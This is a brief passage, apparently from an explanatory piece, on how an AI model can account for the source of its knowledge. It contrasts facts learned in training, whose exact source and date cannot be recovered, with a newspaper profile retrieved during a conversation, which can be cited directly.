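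Neither approach can recover a learning date that wasn't recorded during training. For A, the model in the agency case could accurately answer, "That comes from my training data, which end in December 2025. I can't tell which page it came from or when I read it." For B, it could name the newspaper profile of 20 May 2026 and add that it read the page during this conversation. The model could give a more precise answer about A only if the developer had kept identifiers and dates for the training documents from the start.
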